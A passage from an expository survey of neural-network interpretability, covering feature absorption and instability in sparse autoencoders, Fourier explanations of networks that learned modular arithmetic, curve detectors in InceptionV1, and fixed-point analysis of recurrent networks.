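These interventions show that later layers respond to the directions, and ablating the components of a truth direction in Gemma suggests that some latents also matter in normal use. But an edit can produce a behavior even at a place in the network that is not normally responsible for it, so successful steering does not show that the dictionary divides the activity the way the network does.

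### A general feature and its special case

Chanin and colleagues found that the sparsity penalty can produce the wrong dictionary even if every feature is a direction and few are active at once. A hierarchy, in which one feature never occurs without another, is enough to cause this. For example, a feature for the word "short" never occurs without the feature for "starts with S", which also occurs with many other words.

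Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and "short" with two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. The table compares two dictionaries that both reconstruct the activity perfectly.

| Word | Dictionary | "Starts with S" latent | "Short" latent | Penalty (before multiplying by λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snake | Separate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| short | Separate | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| snake | Absorbed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
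| short | Absorbed | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the absorbed dictionary, the direction of the "short" latent is the sum of both features, so the general latent can stay silent on that word. If p₁₀ is the share of inputs with only the general feature, p₁₁ the share with both, and δ the degree of absorption from 0 to 1, the average penalty is:

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

With 20 per cent of inputs in the first group and 5 per cent in the second, full absorption lowers the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. This assumes that the absorbing latent can have a longer direction than the others. Autoencoders usually give every direction a length of 1, so the latent would need an activity of about 1.41, and the penalty would be 0.27, still below 0.30. When Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on artificial features with these frequencies, it learned the absorbed dictionary.

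They then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, using a public collection of autoencoders called Gemma Scope. They studied first letters because the correct answer is known for every word. One latent in layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct and the share of cases it detects, was 0.81 out of 1. Yet it did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe could read its first letter.

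Another latent, which responded to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction aligned with the probe only about a fifth as closely as the general latent's did, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other latent did. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from this latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect, so the model had been using the absorbed component for spelling.

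Absorption appeared in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably undercounts absorption because it includes only cases in which the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent dominates. It also stops at layer 17, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to another position in the text.

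Reading a latent's strongest responses will not reveal the problem. Every word that activates the "starts with S" latent may start with S, but the list doesn't show which words the latent misses. Someone using a latent to watch for deceptive behaviour would have the same problem, and the cases it missed might matter much more than the word "short".

Absorption is different from feature splitting, in which several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace a general latent in a small one. Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with a capital L and words starting with a lower-case L, which together still covered the letter. Splitting is less harmful than absorption, but it makes it unclear which dictionary size is right.

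### Different dictionaries from the same activity

Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that there is no right size for a dictionary. The latents change with its size, and a second autoencoder trained on the first one's directions can break them down further. In one example that Chanin and colleagues cite, a latent for Einstein divided into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". All of these are reasonable descriptions of Einstein, and the loss gives no reason to think that any one level of detail is the one the network uses.

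Even at a fixed size, the features an autoencoder learns depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with about 33,000 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the starting weights. They then matched the latents of the two dictionaries as closely as possible. They counted a pair as shared if the latents' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both for reading from the layer and for writing back to it. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Only 42 per cent of latents were shared. With nine autoencoders, an average of about 35 per cent of each dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight. For a larger dictionary trained on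 Llama 3 8B, two runs shared 30 per cent.

Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret, so researchers could not discard them all as noise. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of the features a model really uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked what happens to the latents that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent reappeared in 5 per cent or fewer. These figures look better than those of Paulo and Belrose, but they come from a different model and different layer activity, and two latents matched if just the directions that write back to the layer agreed.

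Removing stable latents did much more damage than removing unstable ones, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when the model ran on the reconstructed activity. Unstable latents were active less often, so the researchers removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. The unstable latents tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

The unstable latents differed between runs, but together they covered similar parts of the layer's space. The main directions spanned by the unstable latents in one run accounted well for those in another. An artificial example with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to a single plane, suggests why this can happen. Autoencoders found the other 80 features nearly every time, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can build the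 same points in a plane, and the starting weights determine which set an autoencoder learns.

This qualifies the earlier results, because two dictionaries can have different individual latents and still describe the same region. But the region in GPT-2 was far larger than a plane. By the researchers' measure, the unstable latents occupied around 60 per cent of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones. Knowing a region that large therefore leaves much unknown about the features inside it. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

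More training reduced the problem, but about 8 per cent of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. In the older design with a sparsity penalty, only 0.3 per cent were unstable at a similar number of active latents, but it accounted for 83 per cent of the variance in the layer's activity, compared with 89 per cent for TopK. The researchers also built a new dictionary from the most reproducible latents of several runs. After brief training, it reconstructed the activity about as well as a normal one.

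Reproducibility does not guarantee that a latent is correct. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty whatever the starting weights are, so 96 autoencoders could all learn a "starts with S" latent that fails to activate on the same S words.

### Controls with random weights

A method that finds the features a network has learned should find much less in a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this by training autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described each of 100 latents per autoencoder and used the description to guess whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the latent.

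The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and differed more in the smallest models. Scores fell almost to chance only in another control, in which the researchers gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared.

A network with random weights can still give each word a consistent pattern of activity. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Fs, where s is a sparse list of properties and the columns of F are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WF)s, so the same sparse properties are present in new directions, and an autoencoder can find them. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation, and another is that random networks make activity sparser. Their experiments with artificial data gave some support to both.

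In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they stood for more abstract properties. In the random networks, they mostly responded to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore accept that autoencoders may find things a network has learned, but argue that a good average score for the descriptions does not show that they have. They also mention a study of chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

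Reproducibility distinguished a trained network from a random one better than convincing descriptions did. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, but many latents still had convincing descriptions.

Korznikov and colleagues instead used a trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, they set the dictionary's directions at random and never changed them. In another, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. On Gemma-2-2B, the second version scored 0.88 for the quality of its latents' descriptions, against 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. It did at least as well as the normal autoencoder at editing facts such as the location of Paris.

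A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point can still turn by up to 37 degrees, so up to 36 per cent of its squared length can come from training. With completely fixed directions, the editing score dropped to between 0.57 and 0.62, and in another type of autoencoder the variance accounted for fell from 85 to 58 per cent, so learning the directions evidently helps. But the standard tests barely distinguish a dictionary that has learned freely from one tied to random starting points, so a high score on them is weak evidence that the latents are the model's features.

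The problem is clearer in artificial data, where the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues created activity in 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave each autoencoder one latent per feature. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of autoencoder all accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while one of the other types recovered only 3 features. The data in that case therefore contained enough information to find the features, but most of the autoencoders reconstructed the activity fairly well without finding them.

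### Known and unknown concepts

A dictionary can be useful without being unique or complete if it does something better than simpler methods. One test is detecting a known property from a model's activity. In the first-letter experiments, none of the Gemma Scope autoencoders had latents that did this as well as a linear probe. According to Tiwari and colleagues, a broader study by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders did not consistently improve on probes that didn't use them. Korznikov and colleagues cite negative results from Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) as evidence that autoencoders underperform in applications.

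A probe has an advantage in these comparisons because it learns from labelled examples of the property in question, whereas an autoencoder's latents are fixed before anyone has named a property. The autoencoder also loses whatever part of the activity it fails to reconstruct. But someone who has labelled examples has no reason to give up the probe's advantage, so the comparisons are a fair guide to which method to use.

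Defenders reply that autoencoders are the wrong tool for detecting known properties. Kenny Peng and colleagues make this point in the title of their 2025 paper, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites. Researchers can use a probe only to look for something they have already thought of, but an autoencoder can suggest new things to look for.

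*BehaviorBox* (2025), for example, trains a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of words in context, combined with the probabilities that language models give those words, to find specific kinds of text on which one model does better than another. The latents don't have to be the features of either model. If a latent suggests that one model is worse at a certain kind of phrase, a researcher can collect new examples of that kind and compare the models directly.

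## Fourier analysis of networks that learned modular arithmetic

Fourier analysis always uses the same dictionary, a set of waves, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary, so two runs can produce different ones. Describing a network's activity as a sum of waves doesn't always make it simpler, but it makes it much simpler in networks that have learned modular arithmetic, because of the structure of the arithmetic itself.

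Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Modulo 12, 10 + 3 = 1, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. Each number had its own token, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes between 4 and 6. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but kept failing on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

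### Adding by rotation

The trained network represents each number as a point on several circles. For a modulus P and a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a has the point:

(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/P

When k is 1, the numbers go round the circle in order, like the hours on a clock. When k is 2, each step is twice as long, so counting through all the numbers goes round the circle twice. The network combines the points for a and b using two standard identities:

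cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

It then gives each possible answer c a score:

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. If P is prime, this happens only when c is the right answer.

We can work through 3 + 6 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With k = 1, the point for 3 is (−0.90, 0.43) and the point for 6 is (0.62, −0.78). The identities give:

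(−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22

(0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) = 0.97

The result, (−0.22, 0.97), is the point for 2. The table shows the score for each possible answer at three frequencies.

| Answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

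A single frequency ranks the right answer first, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that nearby answers also score highly. Modulo 113, any single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and some wrong answer a score of 0.998. Adding frequencies helps because the wrong answers that score highly differ from one frequency to another. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores above 2.6.

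### Why waves suit the task

To apply Fourier analysis to this network, we treat a unit's activity on the inputs 0 to 112, in order, as the signal. Any list of 113 values can be written as a sum of waves, so the analysis is informative only if a few waves are enough to closely match the activity.

There is a good reason to expect this for modular addition. Adding a fixed number c to every input shifts the whole list round by c places. In the ordinary description, where each input has its own axis, the shift moves every value to a different axis. A wave keeps its frequency, and only its phase changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses this with complex numbers. If χ(x) = e^(iwx), then:

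χ(x + c) = χ(c) χ(x)

A shift therefore just multiplies each wave by a fixed number. This lets a network use the same few waves for every sum, instead of storing 12,769 separate answers. The argument relies only on the rules of modular addition, so it holds even if the network is unlike anything engineers normally study with Fourier analysis.

The argument shows that waves are a convenient solution, but not that training will find them. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that an idealised version of training does find them in a two-layer network. For modular addition, each neuron almost surely converges to a single frequency under this training.

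### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present in the embeddings, and later parts of the network used only five of those. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the neuron's variance. Ten directions in the neurons' activity, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, accounted for nearly everything the neurons contributed to the logits.

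The researchers then removed these ten directions from the neurons' activity and separately removed everything else. They did a similar test on the logits. Random guessing among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

| What the researchers kept | Loss |
|---|---|
| Everything | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Only the ten directions in the MLP layer | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Everything in the MLP layer except the ten directions | 5.27 |
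| Only the components of the five frequencies in the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

Removing the ten directions made the network do worse than guessing, while removing everything else slightly improved its performance. Self-repair is unlikely to have distorted these results, because the network has no LayerNorm and only linear steps follow the MLP layer. Replacing the activity of the 433 neurons with the fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent and did not affect accuracy.

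Knowing the frequencies helped to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at different points in training with only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them. The network began to rely on them after about 1,400 passes through the data. Its performance on new pairs improved suddenly thousands of passes later, while it was discarding what it had memorised.

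### Two ways to use a circle

Finding the right waves in a network does not show which algorithm it uses. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had normal attention. The other had fixed attention weights, so it could only add the two numbers' vectors together before the MLP layer. Both usually placed the numbers on circles, but the first used the algorithm described above, which the researchers called the clock, and the second used a different one, which they called the pizza.

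The pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. The numbers 6 and 10 have the same sum modulo 12, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 8, directly opposite 2. In fact, every pair whose sum is 4 has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8, so the network can work out the sum from the line. The two algorithms give different scores:

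clock: cos w(a + b − c)

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor in the pizza score shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the network can't distinguish these pairs even though their sums differ. Using several frequencies helps because numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

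When Zhong and colleagues reduced the pizza network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75 per cent. A researcher who tested only the clock formula could have taken that as decent support for the wrong algorithm.

With all the circles in place, the clock formula can fit a pizza network better than the pizza formula does. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that the clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in a pizza network's logits, and the pizza formula only 86 per cent. They traced this to weaker waves in the same neurons, at twice each neuron's main frequency. These waves strengthen the right answer when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, where the pizza algorithm is weakest. ReLU(x) is the average of x and |x|, and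 the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the |x| part's contribution to the logits, while the clock formula explained 85 per cent.

Yip and colleagues also explained how the MLP layer turns the midpoint into the sum, a step that earlier studies had described only by its inputs and outputs. The neurons in each frequency group act like the rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. Their contributions add up to approximately an integral proportional to cos w(a + b − c). In the network they studied most closely, the approximation was off by 3 to 5 per cent.

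Whether the clock and the pizza count as different algorithms depends on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. For instance, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In these networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of numbers at roughly regular intervals, and only the right answer is in every group's set.

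### The dispute over permutations

Modular addition is one example of what mathematicians call a group, a set of operations that we can combine and undo. Another is the set of 120 ways to shuffle five cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. The order matters, unlike in addition. Fourier analysis extends to such groups by replacing waves with irreducible representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying matrices matches combining operations:

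ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

For modular addition, these matrices are rotations, and their entries are the sines and cosines from before.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine shuffles of five cards. They concluded that a network looks up the matrices for the two shuffles, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in their main network's logits, and removing the rest did not change the loss.

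Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and found the same concentration on a few representations. But they found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the simplest representation, which only records whether a shuffle is odd or even. They thought most neurons computed something more specific, such as whether the two shuffles together move the top card to the bottom. The shuffles that do this form a coset.

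Such a neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the first shuffle, depending on where it moves the top card. It receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from the second, depending on the position of the card it moves to the bottom. If the first shuffle moves the top card to second place and the second shuffle moves that card to the bottom, the neuron receives 2 and −2, which cancel. Any total other than zero means the top card does not end up at the bottom. ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so other neurons have to detect those cases. Twenty-five tests of this kind, one for each pair of starting and finishing positions, are enough to identify the shuffle.

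A quantity that depends only on where one card goes also concentrates on a few representations, so the Fourier results fit both explanations. Stander and colleagues supported their explanation by replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which does not set negative totals to zero. The loss fell, as they expected.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons worked together. They found that a network learns a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. Their main example has five vectors, one for each card, and the matrix for a shuffle rearranges the vectors as the shuffle rearranges the cards. The neurons' values concentrate on particular representations because they come from the matrices. But following one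 vector shows only where one card goes, which explains the pattern that Stander and colleagues saw.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into programs that could prove a minimum accuracy for a network without trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, and ran them on 100 networks. The programs based on the coset explanation never guaranteed an accuracy above zero. Those based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, but nothing for about half of them. Many of those networks differed from the explanation in ways the researchers could identify. They acknowledged that a failed guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the program may not capture all of it.

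Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not describe. The results pointed in the same direction as before, so the earlier results were weak evidence for the coset explanation. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts, although they claimed to understand only about half of the networks they examined.

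### Addition in language models

Language models also seem to use waves for ordinary addition, which is not modular. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work by Tianyi Zhou and colleagues (2024) on models including GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The MLP layers used slow waves to approximate the size of the answer, and the attention layers used faster waves for modular arithmetic. For 347 + 285, slow waves could show that the answer is around 630, and a wave that repeats every 10 could show that it ends in 2.

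Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) found that language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line. As a number increases, its point goes round the circles and moves along the line, so 12 and 22 can share a position on one circle but differ along the line. According to *Close enough?*, the models build a helix for a + b from the helices for a and b, and the helix plays a causal role in addition.

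*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) tested whether the open language model Llama uses the same waves in other tasks. The researchers trained probes on addition, then applied them to tasks about cyclic concepts, which repeat as the months do. They found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every task, whatever the length of the cycle in the question. These periods suit decimal numbers. The researchers could also steer the model's answers towards a chosen number by changing its activity along the directions the probes had found. This is stronger evidence that Llama uses these waves than the probes' accuracy alone, especially since the probes had not trained on the cyclic tasks. But clock and pizza networks can have the same circles, so the result does not establish how Llama combines two numbers.

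*Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on ordinary addition from scratch and found that the way numbers were split into tokens affected whether the models learned waves. If the answer takes up several three-digit tokens, the model has to compute each token modulo 1,000. For example, 700 + 600 gives a final token of 300 and carries 1 to the token before it. Models trained this way developed circular representations. When the whole answer fitted into one token, the model could solve the task in several ways, and whether it learned waves depended on the optimiser.

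## Tuning curves and fixed-point analysis where their assumptions held

Fourier analysis worked on modular addition because modular arithmetic is periodic, as waves are. Two methods from neuroscience have also produced explanations of artificial networks that held up in further tests. Tuning curves worked for a family of curve-detecting units in an image classifier, and fixed-point analysis worked for recurrent networks.

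### Ten units that respond to curves

In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues studied ten units in mixed3b, an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. Each unit seemed to respond to curves facing a particular direction. For example, an arch and a bowl face opposite ways, so they should activate different units.

The researchers took photographs that strongly activated one unit and rotated them. As a photograph turned, the unit's activity fell in a roughly bell-shaped pattern and another unit in the family became more active. This suggests that the units detect rotated versions of the same thing. But a photograph contains much besides the curve, so the researchers also drew simple images, as vision scientists do, and varied orientation and curvature separately. Some of these drawings raised a unit's activity to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs.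 Changing a curve's colour or filling it in made little difference.

They used a radial tuning curve to show the whole family in one picture. Direction from the centre represents the orientation of the drawn curve, and distance represents the unit's activity. A unit that responded equally to every orientation would trace a circle, while one that responded only to orientations near 90 degrees would trace a narrow petal pointing that way. The ten units' petals point in different directions and together cover most of the circle. They leave two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, partly because other units in the layer respond to curves in two different orientations.

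A unit that responds to curves might respond just as well to shapes the researchers hadn't drawn, so they also tested angles, which resemble curves but have a corner. The units responded weakly when one side of the angle lined up with part of their preferred curve, and more strongly when both sides did. The response grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. The units also responded somewhat to straight edges in a narrow range of orientations, as expected if an edge counts as a very shallow curve.

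Neuroscientists have used the same strategy. Pasupathy and Connor (2001) tested cells in the visual area V4 with 366 shapes, built by systematically combining convex and concave pieces of outline. All the cells responded to a wide variety of shapes, but most preferred a particular kind of outline in a particular position, such as a concave curve on the right. A test with only a few shapes could easily have made this look like a preference for one whole shape.

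The drawings also showed that barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature could shift a curve detector's activity by several standard deviations. A smooth tuning curve is therefore a good summary of the stimuli a unit responds to most strongly, but it doesn't reliably predict the unit's exact response to a given image.

### Checking the units on photographs

Drawings cannot show what a unit does on the images the network normally receives. Unit 379, one of the ten, was active in only 11 per cent of cases across the ImageNet photographs, and usually weakly. To avoid judging it by its strongest responses alone, Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 image patches from across its range of activity, without seeing how active the unit had been. He used four labels: curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images without a curve. The labels matched the unit's activity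 well, with clear curves at the top of the range and curves facing the wrong way at the bottom.

The strongest responses were so rare, however, that when the unit was active it was usually responding weakly, often to images without an obvious curve. Cammarata and colleagues argued that strong responses should count for more because they have more influence on later layers. If a unit has an activity of 1 on each of 90 images without curves and 30 on each of 10 images with curves, the images with curves are only 10 per cent of the cases but contribute 300 of the total activity of 390, or 77 per cent. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of unit 379's activity.

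The remaining 45 per cent is a large share for a unit supposed to have one function. The researchers attributed it to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the unit by mistake. To support this, they calculated which units in the previous layer had contributed to each response and visualised what those units responded to. Many images labelled as having no curve turned out to contain a faint one. Pictures of clocks were common among the images that activated the unit most strongly, and the same technique showed that it was responding to their curves rather than to clocks as such. But someone who expects to find curves may see them in an ambiguous visualisation, so the photographs alone don't rule out a secondary function.

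### Reading the weights and writing new ones

The weights provide evidence that does not depend on a choice of images. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the weights from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, mixed3a, to the detectors in mixed3b. Each connection between two units is a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. When the two units prefer similar orientations, the positive weights form the shape of the curve, so the later unit becomes active when the earlier one detects small pieces of the curve in the right places. When they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

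The weights also explain some of the tuning results. A straight edge or one side of an angle matches part of the arc, so it produces a partial response. The researchers saw no sign in the weights of a second cause of activity, although they could not explain many of the smaller weights. Later units use the curve detectors to build circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, so the network appears to use the information as well as represent it.

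The most demanding test was to rebuild the detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a network whose weights the researchers set by hand instead of training them. Edge detectors feed into line detectors and simple curve detectors, which feed into the final curve detectors. A small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, according to Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020). The circuit has around 50,000 weights, but the program could be short because most of the units are rotated copies of each other.

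The hand-written detectors responded to drawn curves much like the trained ones across a range of orientations and radii, but they handled varied colours and textures less well. The hand-written circuit is therefore strong evidence that the researchers understood how the network detects a curve's shape, but weaker evidence that they found everything the trained units do, because detectors that copied only the main function could pass the same tests even if the trained units also had a rare secondary one.

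### Why tuning worked here

In InceptionV1, a ReLU on each unit gives the layer a privileged basis, so it is reasonable to ask what a single unit responds to. Where tuning curves misled researchers, either single units had no special status or the important stimulus was missing from the tests.

Orientation is also unusually easy to study, because researchers can rotate a curve through every angle while keeping its colour, thickness and radius the same. They cannot vary the topic of a sentence from songs to history in this way, so someone studying a language model usually has to rely on examples from a collection of text.

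Even in InceptionV1, orientation is sometimes the wrong property to vary. Unit 406 in the next layer, mixed4a, had an accurate orientation tuning curve, which made it look like a detector for upward-facing curves with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. In photographs, it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Cammarata and colleagues concluded that it was better described as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions.

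Finally, the researchers could check their interpretation of the tuning curves against the weights. If the positive weights had not followed an arc, or if large weights had come from units unrelated to curves, they would have had reason to doubt the name "curve detector". Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators had no such check when they named coordinates in BERT from the sentences that activated each one most strongly.

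### The units that resisted

Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80 per cent coverage in the early layers. That left about 70 per cent of the network unexplained, including about 210 of the 1,056 units in the first five layers.

These figures are the researchers' own judgements, and they don't mean that 80 per cent of early units passed the same tests as the curve detectors. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorts the early units into families, but acknowledges that some families are categories of convenience and that many units received only a few minutes' attention. Mixed3b has many units that are hard to describe. Some seem to be partway to detecting an animal's body parts, for example, but still respond to many other things.

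Superposition is one reason units deeper in the network are harder to explain. Olah and colleagues found a unit in mixed4c that detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spread this information across several units that mainly detected dogs. Another unit responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A tuning curve for any one of these properties would miss the unit's responses to the others.

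The curve family also has this problem to some extent. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers and found additional curve features that filled several gaps in the radial tuning curve. A unit that responded to curves in two orientations split mainly into three features, two that each detected a single orientation and one that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the third feature weakened and the other two grew stronger. This suggests that the double response came from superposition, but a stronger penalty also favours splitting, so the trend does not prove that the network itself treats the two curves as separate features. The ten original units do detect curves, but they are probably not the only directions in the layer that do.

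### Finding where a recurrent network comes to rest

A recurrent network updates its state h with the same function at every step:

hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the input at step t, such as the next word of a review. Even if we know every weight in F, it is hard to see what the network will do over hundreds of steps. Neuroscientists also study how the joint activity of many cells changes over time. Hu and colleagues describe this approach as explaining a computation by the paths the activity takes through the space of possible states.

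David Sussillo and Omri Barak set out a way to analyse trained networks like this in *Opening the Black Box* (2013). They held the input constant, so that F depended only on h, and looked for fixed points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged. To find them, they minimised:

q(h) = ½ ‖F(h) − h‖²

The quantity q is half the squared distance that the state moves in one step, so it is zero at a fixed point and positive elsewhere. The researcher searches for states that minimize q, starting from many states that the network visits during its task. Some searches end at states where q is very small but not zero. Sussillo and Barak called these states slow points and showed that they can matter too, since a network can stay near one long enough to use it as a memory.

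The next step is to find out what happens near a fixed point h*. If we push the state away from it by a small amount δ, the next state is approximately:

F(h* + δ) ≈ h* + Jδ

J is the matrix of derivatives of F at h*. It describes how a small change in each coordinate of the state affects every coordinate one step later. Using J replaces F with a linear function that is accurate close to the fixed point. A small push along an eigenvector of J stays along that eigenvector and is multiplied by its eigenvalue, λ, at every step.

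| Eigenvalue | Share of the push left after 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | Almost none |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

An eigenvalue near 1 therefore means the network can store how far an input pushed it in that direction. The displacement decays if the eigenvalue is positive but well below 1, and grows until the linear approximation fails if it is above 1.

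A network with a single unit and the update F(h) = tanh(2h) shows how fixed-point analysis can explain a computation. It has fixed points at 0 and at about 0.96 and −0.96. The eigenvalue at 0 is 2, so a small push away from zero roughly doubles with each update. At the other two points it is about 0.17, so a small push soon disappears. The network can store one bit because it always ends up at one of the two outer points unless it starts at exactly zero. Sussillo and Barak found a larger version of this arrangement in a network trained to remember three bits, with eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of bit values.

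### A running total of sentiment

Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied the method to a more natural task in *Reverse Engineering Recurrent Networks for Sentiment Classification Reveals Line Attractor Dynamics* (2019). They trained several kinds of recurrent network to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, and found fixed points that lay approximately along a line. At these points, one eigenvalue was close to 1, and its eigenvector pointed along the line. Changes to the network's state in most other directions faded much faster.

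Researchers call this arrangement a line attractor. The state returns to the line after a disturbance but can rest almost anywhere along it. Positive words pushed the state one way along the line, negative words the other way, and neutral words had little effect. The output depended on where the state ended up.

If s is the position along the line and w(xₜ) is the push from word xₜ, the linear approximation gives:

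sₜ₊₁ = λsₜ + w(xₜ)

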